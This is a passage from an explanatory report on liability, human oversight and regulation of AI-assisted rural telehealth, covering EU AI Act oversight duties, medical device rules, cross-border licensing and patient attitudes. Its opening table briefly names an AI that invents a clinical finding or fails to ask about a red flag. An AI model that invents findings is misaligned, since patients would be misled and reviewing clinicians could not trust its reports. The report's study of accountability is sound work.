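| The AI invents a finding or never asks about a red flag | Supplier | Full transcript and software version |
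| The stethoscope is in the wrong place | Helper, and the clinic that trained them | Recording, with a note of any difficulty |
| The reviewer approves a diagnosis that the transcript contradicts | Reviewer | What the reviewer opened, and for how long |
| An urgent case waits for hours in the queue | Organisation running the service | Waiting times and staffing |

More than one party may be to blame. If the AI never asks about a symptom, an attentive reviewer might notice the gap. But a reviewer with 60 records to clear in a morning has little chance of noticing it, and did not choose the workload, the AI or the screen layout.

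The main objection to relying on a reviewer's signature is that it can make one clinician liable for errors they had neither the time nor the information to catch, while the supplier and the service point to the signature as proof of safety. Reviewers may respond by sending every doubtful patient to hospital. They may also agree with the AI whenever overriding it seems legally riskier, as in the example of the thyroid nodule.

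Supporters of expert review argue that patients need someone to hold to account. A named, licensed clinician can explain a decision, correct it and answer to a professional regulator. A patient harmed by an unreviewed AI assessment might have to prove that a foreign company's software was faulty, without access to the company's records.

There is good reason to name the reviewing clinician, but not to make that clinician carry all the liability. Norway's Patient Injury Act, for example, allows compensation for failures in care even when no individual is to blame, so a patient can claim without blaming the reviewer. Other services could get closer to this through contracts that make the organisation and the supplier each cover claims arising from their own part of the process. The reviewer would still be responsible for careless decisions, but should also have the power to refuse a case, ask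 for more evidence and close the queue when it becomes unsafe.

Huang and colleagues want the federal government to clarify how hospitals, clinicians and manufacturers share responsibility. They also recommend that more states follow two California laws, one requiring a disclaimer on AI-generated health messages and the other requiring a licensed physician to make an insurer's final decision on whether care is medically necessary. Neither law guarantees the physician enough time to disagree with the AI.

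### European rules for medical AI

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A reviewer with no time to read the record could argue strongly that the organisation had not provided this support.

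These duties do not yet apply to medical AI. Under the original timetable, all of the Act's rules would have applied by August 2027. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved the date to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, which include AI-enabled medical devices (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Omnibus*, 2026). The rules for the high-risk uses listed separately in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027. Those uses include the triage of emergency patients, so some systems that rate urgency may have to comply earlier.

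Many systems could avoid the new duties for longer. A supplier that lawfully put one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. A service that buys an AI in 2028 should therefore ask when that model first went on sale.

The 2026 regulation also allows the European Commission to limit some duties where product law already protects patients equally well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. It may limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include the supplier's duty to make oversight possible but not the user's duty to provide competent overseers.

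Until then, the main safeguard is the Medical Device Regulation (EU) 2017/745. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least class IIa, and higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. An independent body must assess such software before it goes on sale, but the regulation does not generally require a clinician to check each result. The regulation also covers software only if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, so a general chatbot such as o3, which the Norwegian family used, may not be covered even when people use it for diagnosis.

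The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would amend the medical device rules and the list of product laws in the AI Act. The 2026 regulation has already moved machinery to a section of that list where most of the Act does not apply directly. If medical devices were moved there too, Article 14 would no longer apply to them directly, and any duty of human oversight would have to come from the device rules. Norway is not an EU member, so EU laws like these take effect there only after they become part of the European Economic Area agreement and Norwegian law.

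### Licences across borders

Software can interview a patient anywhere, but a reviewer usually needs permission to practise where the patient is. In the United States, this generally means a licence from the patient's state. According to the workshop, licensing remains a barrier to rural telehealth. The international review *Legal and regulatory pathways for telehealth and artificial intelligence in rural health* (Lamem, Alif and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion.

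Licensing limits also lengthen queues. If the two districts in the queueing example were in different states and each reviewer had a licence for only one, the districts could not share reviewers, and the average wait would return to 50 minutes.

Federal law allows the health service for American military veterans to provide telehealth across state lines, so it can draw on a national pool of clinicians. In one case, a veteran in rural North Dakota received cancer treatment under an oncologist in North Carolina and a pharmacist in Kentucky. The programme has treated about 28,000 veterans since 2020, and 41.6% of them live in rural areas.

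In the European Union, by contrast, telemedicine legally takes place in the country where the provider is established, under Directive 2011/24/EU on cross-border healthcare. This makes it easier to use reviewers abroad, but a patient who wants to complain may have to do so in another country and another language. A service should tell patients which country's rules apply before the consultation starts.

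### What rural patients and clinicians want

Shamsi and colleagues interviewed 20 parents of chronically ill children and 15 health workers in rural Iran. Both groups thought AI might help connect patients with specialist care, for example by warning that a child is deteriorating or by avoiding unnecessary travel. Parents distrusted AI that would make decisions on its own. Health workers worried about privacy, extra work and losing their clinical authority. Participants favoured building AI into the existing network of *behvarzan*, community health workers who each serve about 1,500 to 2,500 people.

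These views support a service with a familiar person beside the patient and a clinician who makes the final decision. The Norwegian hub proposal describes a similar service. But the interviews were about expectations, and the sample was too small and too carefully selected to show how common each view is. Parents of chronically ill children may also value a lasting relationship with a clinician more than people who need a single prescription do.

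Patients may also want AI because clinicians have dismissed them. At the American workshop, Sue Sheridan, a patient advocate from a remote part of Idaho, described going to a distant regional hospital with sudden facial paralysis and pain, which staff attributed to stress. ChatGPT suggested Bell's palsy, a disorder of the facial nerve, and clinicians at Sheridan's local hospital confirmed it and began treatment. Sheridan wants patients to have the same information as their clinicians. They would not have it if a service hid the AI's assessment until a reviewer approved it, although showing the assessment early could falsely reassure them.

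Another speaker at the workshop, the nurse practitioner Lyn Behnke, stressed that physical examination remains valuable. In the Catalan study, too, the paediatricians were less satisfied than the families, so high patient satisfaction is weak evidence that a reviewer had enough information to decide.

The Iranian parents wanted a person involved in the decision, but their answers do not show how long they would wait for one. A more useful survey would ask rural patients to make specific choices, such as between an AI's answer now and one checked by a doctor in four hours, for both a mild rash and chest pain.
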